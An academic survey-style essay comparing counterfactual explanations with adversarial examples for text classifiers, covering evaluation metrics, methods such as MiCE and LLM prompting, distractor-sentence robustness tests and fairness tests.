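Whichever definition they use, researchers usually judge counterfactuals by four properties. A counterfactual is valid if it receives the target label. For N edited texts,

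validity = (1/N) · Σ 1[f̂(cᵢ) = y′ᵢ],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. According to the survey, f̂ may stand for human annotators, a fine-tuned classifier, or a vote among several models. A validity of 90% can therefore mean that people assigned the target label to 90% of the edits, or only that a copy of BERT did. The label flip rate is the version that uses a classifier and counts any change of prediction.

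Proximity means that c stays close to x. A common measure is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn x into c, divided by the number of words in x. Changing "riveting" to "tedious" in a four-word sentence gives 1/4. Some studies instead score how similar the two texts are in meaning, which is awkward for label-changing edits because they have to alter the meaning to some degree.

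Edits need to be small so that a change in the prediction can be traced to particular words. If "The film is riveting" becomes "I left the cinema after twenty minutes" and the prediction turns negative, any of the new words could be responsible. If only "riveting" is replaced, that replacement caused the change. Test items also need small edits, so that testers can tell from a failure which distinction the model missed.

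Even a one-word edit doesn't show that the other words were irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues point out that if the closest counterfactual changes an applicant's race, the decision depended on race, but if it leaves race unchanged, the decision may still have depended on it. No program can search all possible texts, so in practice "minimal" means "small". A stricter standard would require that no part of the edit be enough by itself to change the prediction, but Ross and colleagues say their method can't guarantee this.

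Small edits may not be best for training data. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, and they generated looser rewrites with more varied language. Adding these rewrites to the training data improved sentiment classifiers, in some settings by more than adding human-written counterfactuals did.

Fluency matters because a garbled text may change a prediction merely by being unlike anything the model has seen. Researchers often measure it by perplexity,

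perplexity = exp[−(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)],

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each of the n tokens, given the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower values mean more predictable text.

Diversity is the average distance between pairs in a set of counterfactuals for the same text. A single explanation may not help someone who can't act on it. A loan applicant who can't raise their income would rather learn about another change that would have secured the loan.

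### Human editing and automatic search

The survey sorts 66 studies into four families: human editing, joint optimisation, choosing the words to change and then replacing them, and prompting a large language model.

Human editors can revise a text specifically to change its gold label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers $0.65 per edit to make texts fit a new label without unnecessary changes, then had the results checked. Such checks make the new gold label as certain as human agreement allows, but the model's prediction may or may not change. Editing is slow, at about five minutes per film review.

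Joint optimisation turns the formula for counterfactual explanations into a single quantity to minimise,

L = dist(x, c) + λ · ℓ(f(c), y′),

where ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the target and λ sets how much this counts. Wachter and colleagues used a version of this for numerical data, raising λ until the prediction was close enough to the target. Words can't change by tiny amounts as numbers can, so text methods adjust a language model's internal representations instead, or train a generator on many examples. These methods guarantee neither label. A low value of L may come from a very small edit that leaves the prediction just short of changing, so someone still has to check the output.

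Methods that choose words first and then replace them give more control. They may choose words by frequency, grammar or influence on the prediction. The replacements can be antonyms from a dictionary, an inserted "not", or words that a language model proposes. An antonym often changes the gold label, but not always. The prediction is certain to change only if the method runs the model being tested on each edit and discards the edits that leave the prediction unchanged. Madsen and colleagues describe Polyjuice as a tool that generates edits without running the model being tested. To turn these edits into explanations, the user keeps those that change the prediction most.

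### MiCE step by step

MiCE, the method of Ross and colleagues, involves the model from the start. It pairs the classifier to be explained, called the predictor, with an editor, a second network that fills gaps in a text. The editor is T5, a language model pretrained to fill gaps but not to steer a text towards a label.

MiCE trains T5 to fill in blanks with words that fit a given label. For each training text, it computes the gradient of the predictor's score for the text's label with respect to each word's embedding, which measures how strongly a slight change in that word would affect the score. MiCE blanks out the words with the largest gradients, between 20% and 55% of the text, and writes the label in front. T5 then learns to restore the missing words. Since these words matter most to the label, T5 learns which words go with "positive" and which with "negative".

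To explain the prediction for a new text, MiCE proceeds as follows.

1. Rank the words by gradient and blank out some share of them, at most 55%. In "The film is riveting", the first to go would probably be "riveting".
2. Write the opposite label in front, here "negative", and let T5 fill the gaps in 15 different ways. It might propose "tedious", "dull" or "long".
3. Run the predictor on each version. If one of them changes the prediction, try blanking out fewer words, and if none does, try more. This binary search tests four shares in each round.
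4. If no version has changed the prediction, keep the three that came closest and edit them further, for up to three rounds. Otherwise return the edit that worked.

Ross and colleagues applied MiCE to classifiers built on RoBERTa. On IMDB film reviews, it changed the prediction every time and altered 17.3% of the words on average. On newsgroup posts sorted by topic, it succeeded in 99.2% of cases and altered 26.1% of the words. On multiple-choice reading comprehension, the figures were 91.5% and 33.1%.

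The flip rate is a weak measure of edit quality. When the researchers left out the labels in both training and editing, the flip rate on IMDB was still 99.4%, but the edits altered 36.9% of the words, more than twice as many as with labels. With enough attempts, almost any method will find some rewrite that changes the prediction. Steering towards a label keeps the edits small. The search is also slow, at about 15 seconds per film review, because each round after the first needs 180 fillings and 180 runs of the predictor.

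A successful MiCE edit always changes the model's prediction, because the search continues until it does. The gold label often changes too, since T5 tends to insert words typical of the new label, but no one checks whether it has. In one warmly positive review, replacing the closing "7/10" with "4/10" was enough to turn the prediction negative.

### Prompting a large language model

A large language model can write counterfactuals without being trained for the task. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses a short prompt to give GPT-4o a sentence and its true sentiment and ask for the smallest change that reverses that sentiment. The prompt includes an example that changes "I love this movie" to "I dislike this movie". The edit is meant to reverse the gold label, but unless someone checks the output, neither the gold label nor a model's predicted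 label is sure to change.

How often the prediction changes depends heavily on the task. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* prompted three language models to find the influential words in English texts, choose replacements and substitute them. The researchers then ran a version of BERT on the edited texts. Its prediction changed for 87% to 92% of the texts in topic classification, but only for 43% to 51% in natural language inference. Swapping a few telling words may be enough to change a topic, while an edit in inference has to alter how two sentences relate.

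Running the classifier after each attempt helps. In *iFlip*, by Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), a language model writes a draft and the classifier labels it. If the label is not the target, the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The loop stops at the first success because further revision can undo it. The table compares BERT's label flip rates for a single prompt and for this loop, both using Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote its own feedback in words during the loop.

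| Task | Single prompt | Repeated attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| News topics (AG News) | 41.6% | 90.0% |
| Inference, editing the hypothesis (SNLI) | 53.4% | 68.0% |

On the news texts, the gain came with a loss of proximity, as similarity to the original fell from 0.71 to 0.53. Every edit that passes the loop's check has changed the prediction, but no human reads the edits as part of that check.

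A language model can also use counterfactuals to explain its own predictions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models each label a text, edit it so that the model's own label would change, and then label the edited text. The flip rate, the share of edits that changed the label, rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

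In one condition, the models had to name the key evidence for their prediction and then edit that evidence. This made their edits smaller and more likely to fall on words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but the edits changed the models' own predictions less often. They therefore looked more sensible to people but explained the models less accurately.

To be sure that an edit has changed both the gold label and the model's prediction, a researcher has to ask people and run the model. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with human editors on 76 film reviews where the human edit had changed both, with RoBERTa as the model. The human editors changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE changed 17.9%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the humans had changed. An edit can therefore change the gold label and the prediction and still miss other words on which the prediction depends.

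## Whether the two are different things

TextFooler is designed to attack a classifier and MiCE to explain one, but both look for a small edit that changes the classifier's prediction, and neither uses a person to label the edited text. Some researchers have concluded that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are the same thing. Others distinguish them by purpose, kind of data or gold label. The distinction affects how to interpret a test, because a changed prediction is a fault in the model if the edited text is considered an adversarial example, but may be correct if it is considered a counterfactual.

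### The case for identity

Joint optimisation looks for a counterfactual explanation by minimising dist(x, c) + λ · ℓ(f(c), y′). The attack of Carlini and Wagner, a standard one against image classifiers, minimises

dist(x, x′) + λ · ℓ(x′),

where ℓ(x′) is zero or less exactly when the classifier gives x′ the attacker's target label. Apart from the symbols, this is the same problem. DeepFool, another image attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the classification. Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, fit a third attack into the same formula. It searches only within a fixed distance of the original, which amounts to treating anything further away as infinitely far.

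When Wachter and colleagues first proposed counterfactual explanations, they wrote that the DeepFool attack essentially finds "a counterfactual by a different name". But they noted that attacks on images usually change many pixels slightly, whereas a person can only use an explanation that changes a few features. They added that the altered images also seem to lie just outside the space of real images, so they do not describe the kind of "possible world" that a counterfactual statement is about.

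Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept the equivalence and reject both reservations, about sparsity and about possible worlds. Earlier experiments had shown that changing a single pixel can make a network misclassify most images, and a change that sparse still explains nothing. Adversarial images can also exist in the physical world, since attackers have printed them, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled the classifier. Text offers a similar counterexample. BERT changed its prediction for a review when "Skip the film" became "Skip the films", an edit that added one letter and produced a sentence anyone might have written.

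Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, proved that some methods from the two fields give identical answers when the model is linear, at least in the neighbourhood of the input. Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a score h(x) = w · x + b and grants the loan if the score is above zero. The shortest step that brings a rejected applicant to the boundary is

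δ = −h(x) · w / ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If income has a weight of 3 and savings a weight of 4, and the applicant's score is −5, then δ = (5/25) · (3, 4). The applicant needs 0.6 units more income and 0.8 units more savings, which raises the score by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. DeepFool takes exactly this step. So does the method of Wachter and colleagues if its target score is zero and λ has the right value, and so does Carlini and Wagner's attack with a matching constant.

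On real data, the methods agreed closely but not perfectly. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared how the methods ranked criminal defendants' features when trying to change a neural network's bail decision. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order.

| | Counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues | Counterfactual method restricted to realistic inputs |
|---|---|---|
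| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Attack restricted to realistic inputs | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Each counterfactual method agreed best with the attacks that search in the same way. Agreement depended much less on whether a method was designed to explain or to deceive.

These experiments used tables of personal data, not text, and allowed every feature to change, including ones that a counterfactual method would often hold fixed. A more basic limitation is that none of the methods uses the gold label, so two of them finding the same input does not show whether the model's new answer is right.

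### Purpose, presentation and kind of data

If the mathematics is the same, the two may still differ in purpose. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, say that besides producing the desired prediction, a useful counterfactual should change few features, leave alone those a person cannot change, and stay close to real data. An attacker mainly wants the change to go unnoticed. Verma and colleagues therefore hold that the two terms are not interchangeable, even though the optimisation problems are similar.

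Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish flipping a decision from explaining it. In their view, only a counterfactual shows people how the features must change. *FOCUS* (2019), which presents a way to explain models built from decision trees, similarly contrasts fooling a model with explaining it. It adds that changes to the terms in a sentence are meant to be noticeable because they are the explanation.

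These descriptions fit most of the research, but Freiesleben argues that they cannot define the two concepts. Someone may study counterfactuals to deceive a system, and an attacker may want realistic inputs because they are harder to detect. On this view, the contrast between flipping and explaining concerns only how people present the result. Freiesleben wants a definition that holds whatever the user intends.

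The demand that a definition leave out intentions is debatable, because some ordinary concepts depend on them. A copy of a painting is a forgery only if someone means to pass it off as the original. For testing, though, a definition without intentions is more useful, because a tester who sees a classifier label "The movie is riveting" as negative can tell that the label is wrong without knowing why anyone wrote the sentence.

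Browne and Swift offer another explanation, based on the input. A counterfactual explains a decision if its features mean something to people, as income and age do. A rejected loan applicant can understand that a different age would have secured the loan, and may object to the decision for that reason. The same calculation applied to raw data, such as pixels or letters, produces adversarial examples, because people learn nothing from being told that one pixel should have been redder.

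TextFooler creates adversarial examples by replacing whole words, but this account, applied to text, would class word replacements as explanatory and misspellings as adversarial. A reader can easily understand that a classifier changed its answer when "film" became "movie", and the new answer is still wrong.

Freiesleben gives a counterexample in which a bank's model has learned from old records that people with more pets are more likely to repay loans. A rejected applicant falsely claims two extra pets and gets the loan. The number of pets is as meaningful to people as income is, yet the applicant has tricked the model. The same change could also explain the rejection, and an applicant who learned that two more pets would have secured the loan would have good grounds to contest the decision. So a change to a meaningful feature can be adversarial and still help explain the model.

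### The perfect classifier

Freiesleben instead looks for the difference in the true label. The argument goes as follows.

1. Imagine a classifier that gives the true label to every input that has one.
2. This classifier still has counterfactuals. For a picture of a 3, there is a closest picture that it labels differently, such as a 9 that looks much like the 3.
3. An adversarial example must be an input that the classifier gets wrong.
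4. The perfect classifier gets nothing wrong, so it has no adversarial examples.
5. If a model can have counterfactuals without having adversarial examples, the two concepts are not the same.

On this account, an example is adversarial only if the model misclassifies it, but it can be counterfactual whether or not the model classifies it correctly.

The first premise is easy to accept. It only requires that a classifier that makes no mistakes be conceivable, and for simple tasks real ones exist. For example, a one-line program can detect without error whether a sentence contains a question mark. Deleting the mark from a question produces a counterfactual, but no edit produces an adversarial example. Tasks such as sentiment analysis are harder because some texts have no single true label, but the premise covers only inputs that have one.

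The second premise has a small gap. Freiesleben's claim that a counterfactual exists whenever the model labels some other input differently can fail when inputs are continuous numbers. If an alarm sounds only above 30 degrees, there is no lowest temperature at which it sounds, because there is always a lower one that is still above 30. The problem does not arise for text if distance is the number of edited words, because these counts are whole numbers and one of them must be the smallest. The argument also needs only one classifier for which counterfactuals exist, and the question-mark program is one.

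The argument depends mostly on its third premise. DeepFool's definition, which Wachter and colleagues had in mind, requires only the smallest change that alters the classification. By that definition a perfect classifier does have adversarial perturbations, so anyone who accepts it can reject the premise and still treat adversarial and counterfactual examples as identical. Freiesleben replies that nobody would call a correctly classified input adversarial, because it gives an attacker nothing to exploit. Usage in text research supports this. No one would report a successful attack if a classifier switched to negative when "riveting" was changed to "tedious". The argument therefore succeeds only in supporting a particular use of the word "adversarial", and it will not persuade someone who uses the word differently.

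Nor was the premise new. *FOCUS* had already described adversarial examples as counterfactuals whose new prediction is incorrect.

The last step is valid, but it shows only that the concepts differ. One text can still fall under both, as Freiesleben concedes. "The movie is riveting", which the model wrongly labels negative, is an adversarial example. It is also a counterfactual, because it differs from the original by one word, so no closer edit changes the prediction.

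Freiesleben adds a second, less important difference. A counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, because a reader may mistake any unnecessary change for part of the explanation's cause. An adversarial example need only be close enough for the attacker's purpose. An attacker may prefer a larger change, because adversarial inputs far from the decision boundary are more likely to fool other models too.

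This second condition is too strict for most work on text, where "minimal" in practice means "small". An edit slightly larger than necessary can still be informative, as Freiesleben acknowledges.

### How often the two coincide

Unlike a perfect classifier, a real model may misclassify the closest input that changes its prediction, and Freiesleben offers an explanation of when it does. Training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those of different classes lie far apart. The nearest image with a different prediction is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable on such images. Tables have fewer features, which depend on one another in simpler ways, and methods for explaining decisions often add constraints that keep the result realistic. The same formula therefore tends to produce adversarial examples for images and sensible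 counterfactuals for loan applications.

Even a short sentence, like an image, has a vast number of neighbours, and the model has seen almost none of them in training. An unconstrained search for the smallest edit that changes a prediction is therefore likely to find many model errors.

Leemann and colleagues tested how often adversarial and counterfactual examples coincide, though again with tabular data. They consider a bank where a model scores applicants but human experts make the final decision. An applicant wants advice that will convince both the model and the experts. They call a change "non-adversarial recourse" if it alters the model's prediction and the new prediction is correct.

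One study ran three explanation methods and three attacks on four datasets about law school, credit and crime. No experts were available to label the altered records, so another classifier labeled them instead. It used only some of the features and decided by a vote among the five most similar records. If the first change to a record did not change this classifier's label, the program went 10% further in the same direction, up to five times.

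The explanation method DiCE and the attack PGD usually produced the largest shares of non-adversarial changes. The other two attacks often produced a larger share than the explanation method of Wachter and colleagues. One reason is that the attacks made larger changes, whereas explanation methods tend to stop just past the model's decision boundary, where the experts may still disagree.

The quality of the model mattered more. Leemann and colleagues retrained simple models after flipping a random quarter of the training labels. Accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, but the recourse became clearly more adversarial across datasets and methods. This fits the argument from the perfect classifier, since a search has fewer errors to find in a more accurate model. The substitute for the experts is a weak point, because its decisions are only guesses at what people would say. Still, the experiment gives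 good reason not to infer the kind of example from the name or purpose of the program that produced it.

### How the definitions overlap

The gold label can separate the two kinds of example, but how cleanly depends on the definition of a counterfactual. Assume that the model labelled the original text correctly, so f(x) = O(x), and that any sufficiently small edit qualifies.

If a counterfactual only has to change the prediction, every adversarial example in the narrow sense is also a counterfactual, because it satisfies f(x′) ≠ f(x). Leemann and colleagues reach the same conclusion about recourse after dropping the condition that it be the closest possible change. With that condition, the two sets only overlap, because some adversarial examples are not the closest possible change.

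If a counterfactual must change the gold label, so that O(x′) ≠ O(x), it cannot also be a narrow adversarial example, which has O(x′) = O(x). The same is true if a counterfactual must change both the gold label and the prediction.

Some definitions of an adversarial example are broader. The broadest counts any small edit that leaves the model with a wrong answer, f(x′) ≠ O(x′). Suppose the gold label changes and the model fails to notice. Then

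f(x′) = f(x) = O(x) ≠ O(x′),

so the edited text is adversarial in the broad sense. "The film is tedious", still labelled positive, would be a counterfactual because its gold label changed and an adversarial example because the model got it wrong. Under this definition, the adversarial examples include over-stable failures as well as over-sensitive ones, and a single success rate would mix the two.

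Freiesleben's own definition falls between the narrow and broad definitions. It requires the prediction to change and to be wrong, but it doesn't require the gold label to stay the same. With two labels, this is equivalent to the narrow definition, because if a prediction moves from positive to negative and is wrong, the gold label must still be positive.

The equivalence fails when there are three labels. Suppose a model correctly labels the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" as entailment. Changing the hypothesis to "There are animals outside" keeps the gold label. Changing it to "There are no animals outdoors" makes the gold label contradiction, and the model may then predict entailment, contradiction or neutral. The table shows how each definition classifies the possible results.

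| Definition | "animals outside", model says neutral | "no animals", model says entailment | "no animals", model says contradiction | "no animals", model says neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: prediction changes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual: gold label changes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual: both change | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual: both change and agree | No | No | Yes | No |
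| Adversarial: prediction changes, gold label stays | Yes | No | No | No |
| Adversarial: prediction changes and is wrong | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Adversarial: any wrong prediction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

In the last column, the model's prediction changes from entailment to neutral, but the correct label is contradiction because the premise rules out the hypothesis. A test that only checks whether the prediction and the correct label both changed would count this as a success. If a model labeled 70 of 100 such edits contradiction and the other 30 neutral, that test would score it at 100%, although its accuracy is 70%.

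Requiring the two labels to agree prevents this error. If the original prediction was right, it also removes the need to check separately that the gold label changed, because f(x′) = O(x′), f(x′) ≠ f(x) and f(x) = O(x) together imply O(x′) ≠ O(x).

The last step fails when the original prediction was wrong. In the story about Mark's flights, MiCE's edit moved the model from a wrong answer to the right one, while the correct answer stayed the same. The edit meets Leemann and colleagues' formal definition of non-adversarial recourse, although they also describe such recourse as changing the true label. It is not an adversarial example under any of the definitions in the table, because the model ended up with the right answer. To classify an edit like this, a tester therefore needs the model's label and the true label for both the original and the edited text.

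### Where language researchers draw the line

Researchers who build tests from text usually distinguish adversarial from counterfactual examples mainly by the gold label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. An adversarial edit changes the model's decision but leaves the gold label the same. People who write contrast sets change the gold label, and they do this without consulting a model so that the items do not reflect one model's quirks.

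People make adversarial examples and contrast sets in almost opposite ways, but the same text can be both. Gardner and colleagues formally define a contrast set as any sample of labelled texts close to the original, and say only that the new texts "typically" have a different label. A text that keeps its label can therefore belong to a contrast set, and if a model wrongly changes its answer on that text, the text is also an adversarial example in the narrow sense.

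Madsen and colleagues apply the same criterion to explanations, and add that some researchers confuse the two terms because both kinds of example are small, fluent edits that change a prediction. Under their criterion, no example is both adversarial and counterfactual, and someone who discovers that "movie" makes a classifier predict "negative" has learned something about the classifier but has not found a counterfactual explanation.

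Ross and colleagues draw no such line in their method, so MiCE's search does not exclude adversarial examples. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of how researchers interpret language models, goes further and treats adversarial attacks as one way to generate contrastive examples, its term for minimal edits that change a prediction. The survey by Madsen and colleagues classifies them the opposite way because it starts from different definitions, but the two surveys do not disagree about any fact.

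The survey of textual counterfactuals by Wang and colleagues contains both views. Its formula includes adversarial examples, while the ideal given in an appendix meant to distinguish the two is a counterfactual that also changes the human judgement. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the second is only an ideal, but a reader who relies on the formula alone will draw the boundary differently from one who also uses the appendix.

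The boundary is also hard to see in the survey's list of methods, which includes PAWS, a collection of reordered sentence pairs that its full title calls "paraphrase adversaries". That name refers to their power to fool models. But in some pairs, such as the one about flights to and from New York, the swapped words change the meaning and therefore the correct answer, so Wang and colleagues could reasonably count them as counterfactuals. *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022) describes an ongoing debate over whether adversarial and counterfactual examples are similar or different. In a case like PAWS, both names can be right, and what a particular failure means depends on the gold label and the model's answer for that pair.

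## Cases the definitions do not settle

For most edits, the gold label is enough to tell whether a changed prediction is an error. Some common tests are harder to classify because their names suggest the wrong behaviour or the edited text has no single gold label.

### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang tested models' reading comprehension by adding a sentence to the end of the passage and leaving the question unchanged. Their main method, AddSent, builds this sentence in four steps.

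1. Alter the question so that it asks about something else. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
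4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that conflicts with the right answer.

AddSent then runs the model on each approved sentence and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The added sentence changes the passage's meaning by introducing a new claim, but it doesn't change the correct answer, so a sound model should ignore it.

Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. F1 measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. People's scores fell too, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but largely because AddSent counts the worst of up to five versions and people make occasional mistakes on any version. When Jia and Liang instead added one approved sentence at random, without consulting a model, people scored 89.2%, while the four models they studied most closely scored between 39.0% and 46.9%.

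Jia and Liang's passages with an added sentence are adversarial examples in the narrow sense, because the gold label stays the same and the model's answer becomes wrong. Compared with the original passage, the error counts as over-sensitivity, because the model changed an answer it should have kept. Jia and Liang diagnose over-stability because they compare the added sentence with one that would really answer the question. "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" does not answer the question of where Tesla moved in 1880, but the models treated such sentences as if they did. In 96.6% of the failures, the model took its answer from the added sentence. To avoid this error, a model has to be more sensitive to differences between sentences.

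The diagnosis does not fit every distractor. In another version, a program searched for ten common words that would confuse the model, without drawing on the question. The resulting gibberish cut the average F1 score of the four models from 75.7% to 46.1%. Because gibberish does not resemble an answer, the failure looks more like over-sensitivity.

Later studies allow a similar comparison between plausible and meaningless additions. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), four plausible fake paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 score from 91.1% to 77.0%. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested both kinds of addition on seven reasoning models. On multi-step reading questions from the MuSiQue dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% without additions, 85.0% with a random document and 37.4% with text a language model wrote to resemble the question. This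 pattern fits over-stability. On competition maths, however, the two additions did about equal harm, lowering the score from 87.7% to 81.3% and 83.2%.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of each question. GPT-5.5's accuracy on four benchmarks changed by at most 0.9 points. GPT-5.4's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 2.1 points overall, but by an average of 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, after a correction for random variation. Gains on other questions hid much of this loss. No reader could mistake invented words for evidence, so these changes are over-sensitivity.

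Plausible additions can also lower current models' average accuracy. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, added an irrelevant passage to sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, and average accuracy across 38 models fell by 12.3 points. All but one model did worse. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The final answers usually followed from the written reasoning, which suggests that the models treated the irrelevant passage as part of the problem.

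Training on distractors can hide the fault without removing it. When Jia and Liang retrained one model on distractors, its F1 score on AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. But it scored only 39.2% when they moved the distractor to the start of the passage and used different fake answers. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports a model that gives exactly the right answer to 89.89% of AddSent questions and 90.73% of ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the model handles AddSent well, but only tests with differently built distractors can show whether it has learned to tell relevant sentences from similar ones.

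### Meaning and label

Some edits keep a text's meaning but change its correct label, the reverse of what a distractor does. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a model has to date a text as Modern or Early Modern English, and the edit replaces "why" with "wherefore". The model should change its prediction, so the edit is a counterfactual in the gold-label sense. An attack that screens its edits only for similar meaning would accept this one and then count the model's correct new answer as a success. The same could happen in any task that labels the wording of a text, such as judging how formal it is.

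Wang and colleagues' distinction between meaning and label matters because the same kind of edit can keep the label in one task and change it in another. *NLP Verification* (2024) applies negation, among other edits, to medical queries that a classifier has to recognise as medical. "Should I take this with food?" and "Should I not take this with food?" differ in meaning, but both are medical queries, so the label stays the same. In sentiment analysis, negation often reverses the label.

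| | Gold label stays | Gold label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning stays | "film" to "movie" in a review | "why" to "wherefore" in a text to be dated |
| Meaning changes | Distractor sentence added to a passage | "riveting" to "tedious" in a review |

The model should keep its answer in the first column and change it in the second, whatever the row.

### Fairness tests

Some fairness tests examine how a prediction changes when a text mentions a different group of people. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a probability of 2%. They call each sentence a counterfactual of the other, but neither is toxic, so the prediction should stay the same. Their criterion is

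|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every swap of identity words, where f is here the predicted probability of toxicity and ε is a small tolerance.

The name "counterfactual" refers to what the model would have predicted if the text had mentioned someone else, and does not imply that the correct answer changes. Judged by the gold label, a failed test is closer to an adversarial example, and Garg and colleagues describe their counterfactuals as a subset of adversarial examples.

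Failing the fairness test is not the same as having an adversarial example, because the direction of the swap matters. If a classifier is right about a sentence with "straight" but wrong when the word is "gay", changing "straight" to "gay" produces an adversarial example, while changing "gay" to "straight" corrects an error. The fairness test counts both as the same failure. A model can also fail the test when its probability moves from 60% to 95% but the predicted label stays the same, and it can pass by being equally wrong about both groups.

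Some swaps of demographic words change the correct answer. "That's so gay" is often an insult, while "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric and argue that a model should not have to treat them alike. They expected fewer asymmetric pairs among non-toxic comments, so they analysed those comments separately. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) describes an inference item whose label changes when the gender is swapped, because the item relies on the contrast between an aunt and an uncle. Such cases seem to be uncommon. When an expert labelled 125 texts with swapped demographic words from five tasks, 116 of the labels matched the original, and most of the mismatches came from noise in the source data.

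The result of a fairness test also depends on which sentences the testers happen to have. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, measured the bias of a sentiment classifier as

B = average of [f(x with "actress") − f(x with "actor")],

where f is the predicted probability that the text is positive. They kept only test sentences on which the swap made almost no difference, to see whether a hidden bias would emerge. Two sentences remained for this pair of words, and B was slightly negative. The researchers then changed up to three other words in each, which gave 141,780 natural-sounding sentences, and B became positive. B can still miss a bias if the classifier favours "actress" in some sentences and "actor" in others, because the differences cancel out. Garg and colleagues avoid this by averaging absolute differences.

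Zhang and colleagues used the same two-step method to test robustness to synonyms. For each test sentence, they searched for a close neighbour whose predicted label would change if one word were replaced with a synonym. Against a network trained to withstand synonym swaps, a standard attack on the test sentences themselves succeeded 23.0% of the time, while the two-step search found a vulnerable neighbour for 96.0% of the sentences. However, some of these changed predictions are not model errors. In a sample of successful searches, human raters judged that the swap preserved the sentiment in only 71% of the neighbours, compared with 85% of the original sentences.

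Zhang and colleagues note that a text can be adversarial relative to a neighbour of the original text but not relative to the original itself. Suppose a classifier correctly labels the original, "The film is riveting", and its neighbour, "The film is tedious", but labels "The movie is tedious" positive. Compared with the neighbour, this last sentence is an adversarial example, because only the prediction changed. Compared with the original, it is an over-stable failure, because the gold label changed and the prediction did not. "Adversarial" in the narrow sense therefore describes a pair of texts, not a single text.

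They draw the distinction because the final text differs in meaning from the original, but requiring the same meaning is stricter than requiring the same gold label. In one example, a scathing review compares its subject to a bad school production of *Grease*. Replacing "grease" with "musicals" and "bad" with "unhealthy" makes the classifier label the review positive, although it is still scathing. By the gold label, the result is adversarial to the original as well.

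### Texts on which readers disagree

All these judgements assume that O(x′) has a single value. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five annotators relabel each of 225 SNLI inference pairs whose gold label was neutral. The annotators were unanimous on only 105 pairs. On the 39 pairs that split three to two, their average confidence was still 4.67 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 5.39 on the unanimous pairs, so many of them evidently disagreed without feeling unsure. The researchers selected the pairs to study what happens when a picture replaces the premise, so the rate of disagreement may not hold for SNLI as a whole.

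On such texts, a majority vote can show a change of label that no edit caused. Suppose 60% of all readers would call a pair an entailment and 40% would call it neutral. The probability that a random panel of five has a neutral majority is

10(0.4)³(0.6)² + 5(0.4)⁴(0.6) + (0.4)⁵ ≈ 0.32.

Two separate panels would therefore reach different majorities about 43% of the time, even if they read exactly the same text.

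An alternative is to compare the full distributions of votes. Riedler and colleagues do this for the text and picture versions of each pair, and one of their measures is the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ · Σ |p(ℓ) − p′(ℓ)|,

where p(ℓ) and p′(ℓ) are the shares of annotators who choose label ℓ for each version. Between a unanimous vote and a split of three to two for the same label, the distance is 0.4. A sound model's probabilities should shift in the same direction and by a similar amount. If the model has to give one label, switching to the minority's choice is not clearly an error, and neither "adversarial" nor "counterfactual" fits without qualification.

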